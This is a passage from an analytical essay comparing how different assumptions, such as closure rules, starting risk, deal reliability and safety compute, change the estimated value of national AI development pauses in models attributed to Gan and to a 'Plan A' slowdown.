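No slowdown is certain to hold. If both plans were equally likely to fail, Plan A would always do better on these numbers, so the case for the simpler plan depends on it being much easier to enforce. That is plausible, but the co-author gives no separate estimate of how likely the simpler plan is to hold.

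The 95% figure matters less. Kokotajlo is more pessimistic and thinks Plan A leads to a great future at most 85% of the time. Using 85% instead of 95% lowers the gain at q = 50% by only 5 percentage points.

### Whether the first arrival ends the danger

The next table compares Gan's two closure rules. Under the first-arrival rule, the danger ends once either country finishes its takeoff. Under the independent rule, the other country's programme continues after that point. The table also includes a lower starting risk, because the choice of rule has a very different effect at that level. The starting risk is the chance of catastrophe if one country goes through the takeoff at full speed with no rival.

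| | First-arrival, starting risk 75% | Independent, 75% | First-arrival, 25% | Independent, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% | 28% | 58–67% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% | 7% | 43–45% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% | 1% | 27–28% |
| Value of the leader's pause | 51 points | 5 points | about 21 points | 13–23 points |
| Value of the mutual pause | 73 points | 20 points | about 27 points | 30–39 points |

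Gan reports the risks at 75% and the 28% figure. The other figures in the 25% columns are calculated from these, since lowering the starting risk from 75% to 25% multiplies every cumulative hazard by 0.2075. For example, a risk of 79% corresponds to a hazard of 1.56, which becomes 0.32, or a risk of about 28%. The ranges appear because Gan rounds to whole percentages. A reported 99% could be anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, and the hazard varies widely across that range.

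At a starting risk of 75%, the mutual pause reduces risk by about 1.4 times as much as the leader's pause under first-arrival closure, but by four times as much under independent closure. Some of that advantage comes from the mutual pause lasting a year longer, and Gan doesn't report how much a 12-month mutual pause would reduce risk under independent closure.

An analyst who is unsure which rule is right can average their results. If the two rules are equally likely, the average risk reduction is 28 points for the leader's pause and 46.5 for the mutual pause. Both figures rise by about 5 points for each additional 10 percentage points of confidence that the winner can end the danger.

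At a starting risk of 25%, the closure rule matters much less. It may lower the value of the leader's pause by up to 8 points or barely change it, and it raises the value of a mutual pause by a few points. Independent closure makes the world more dangerous, but a pause is worth most when the risk is high and the pause can remove most of it. When a race is already 80% likely to end in catastrophe, the follower's later danger can add at most 20 points to the risk of racing, while it adds far more to the risk that remains after a pause. At a lower starting risk, the follower's later danger adds 30 points or more to the risk of racing, and a mutual pause removes much of that.

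Measuring the benefit in percentage points also understates it when catastrophe is nearly certain. Under independent closure with a starting risk of 75%, the mutual pause raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from about 1% to 21%. That chance is still poor, but the pause removes about two thirds of the cumulative hazard.

Some estimates of the starting risk are lower than 25%. Gan's ceilings paper mentions surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% to 10%. With the hazard scaled to 10%, a race between the two countries has a risk of about 12% under first-arrival closure. Under that rule, a pause could then reduce the risk by at most about 12 percentage points, even with full compliance.

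### Which assumptions matter most

The next table ranks the changes in assumptions by how many points each takes off a pause's value. Rows marked "arithmetic" apply a formula to published figures.

| Change | Value before | Value after | Points lost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first arrival no longer ends the danger (mutual pause) | 73 | 20 | 53 | Gan |
| Starting risk is 25% instead of 75% (mutual pause) | 73 | 27 | 46 | Gan, arithmetic |
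| Safety research gets no compute (leader's pause) | 51 | 9 | 42 | Gan |
| The deal has a 50% chance of holding instead of 100% | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 | Plan A, arithmetic |
| The follower refuses to sign, so the leader pauses alone for 12 months instead of both pausing for 24 | 73 | 51 | 22 | Gan |
| The full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 (leader's pause) | 51 | 38 | 13 | Gan |
| A failed deal leaves no chance of a great future instead of 20%, at q = 50% | 37.5 | 27.5 | 10 | Plan A, arithmetic |

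The Plan A rows measure the chance of a great future and Gan's measure the risk of catastrophe, so their points aren't strictly comparable. The order also depends on which changes seem reasonable to test. A 60% chance of holding would lower Plan A's result by 30 points, and a 30% chance would lower it by 52.5, almost as much as the closure rule changes the result for the mutual pause.

The closure rule ranks first only in Gan's model, and only because the starting risk is so high. If the starting risk were 25%, the rule would rank near the bottom. The rule also makes much less difference to the leader's pause if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

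The effect of q depends less on the choice of model, because a pause's value is proportional to q in any model if failure does no harm. The loss from the risk of breakdown depends on how long the agreement has to last. A 50% chance of breakdown spread evenly over ten years gives a two-year pause an 87% chance of surviving, so Gan's two-year mutual pause would be worth about 64 points instead of 73. However, a complete halt is harder to sustain than Plan A's gradual slowdown, so 87% may be too optimistic.

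The table has no row for the hidden share of compute because the catch-up formula gives months, not probabilities. Converting months into risk requires assumptions about how far beyond the frozen frontier the danger starts and whether inspectors would find the project before it got there. If inspectors keep the project from growing, raising its share from 0.5% to 1% makes no difference in a three-year pause, because it can't catch up at either share. In a five-year pause, the project catches up before the end at 1% but not at 0.5%.

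Gan's main inputs and Plan A's estimates both come from the AI Futures Project. If that group is too pessimistic about what happens without a pause, both sets of results overstate what a successful pause would achieve.
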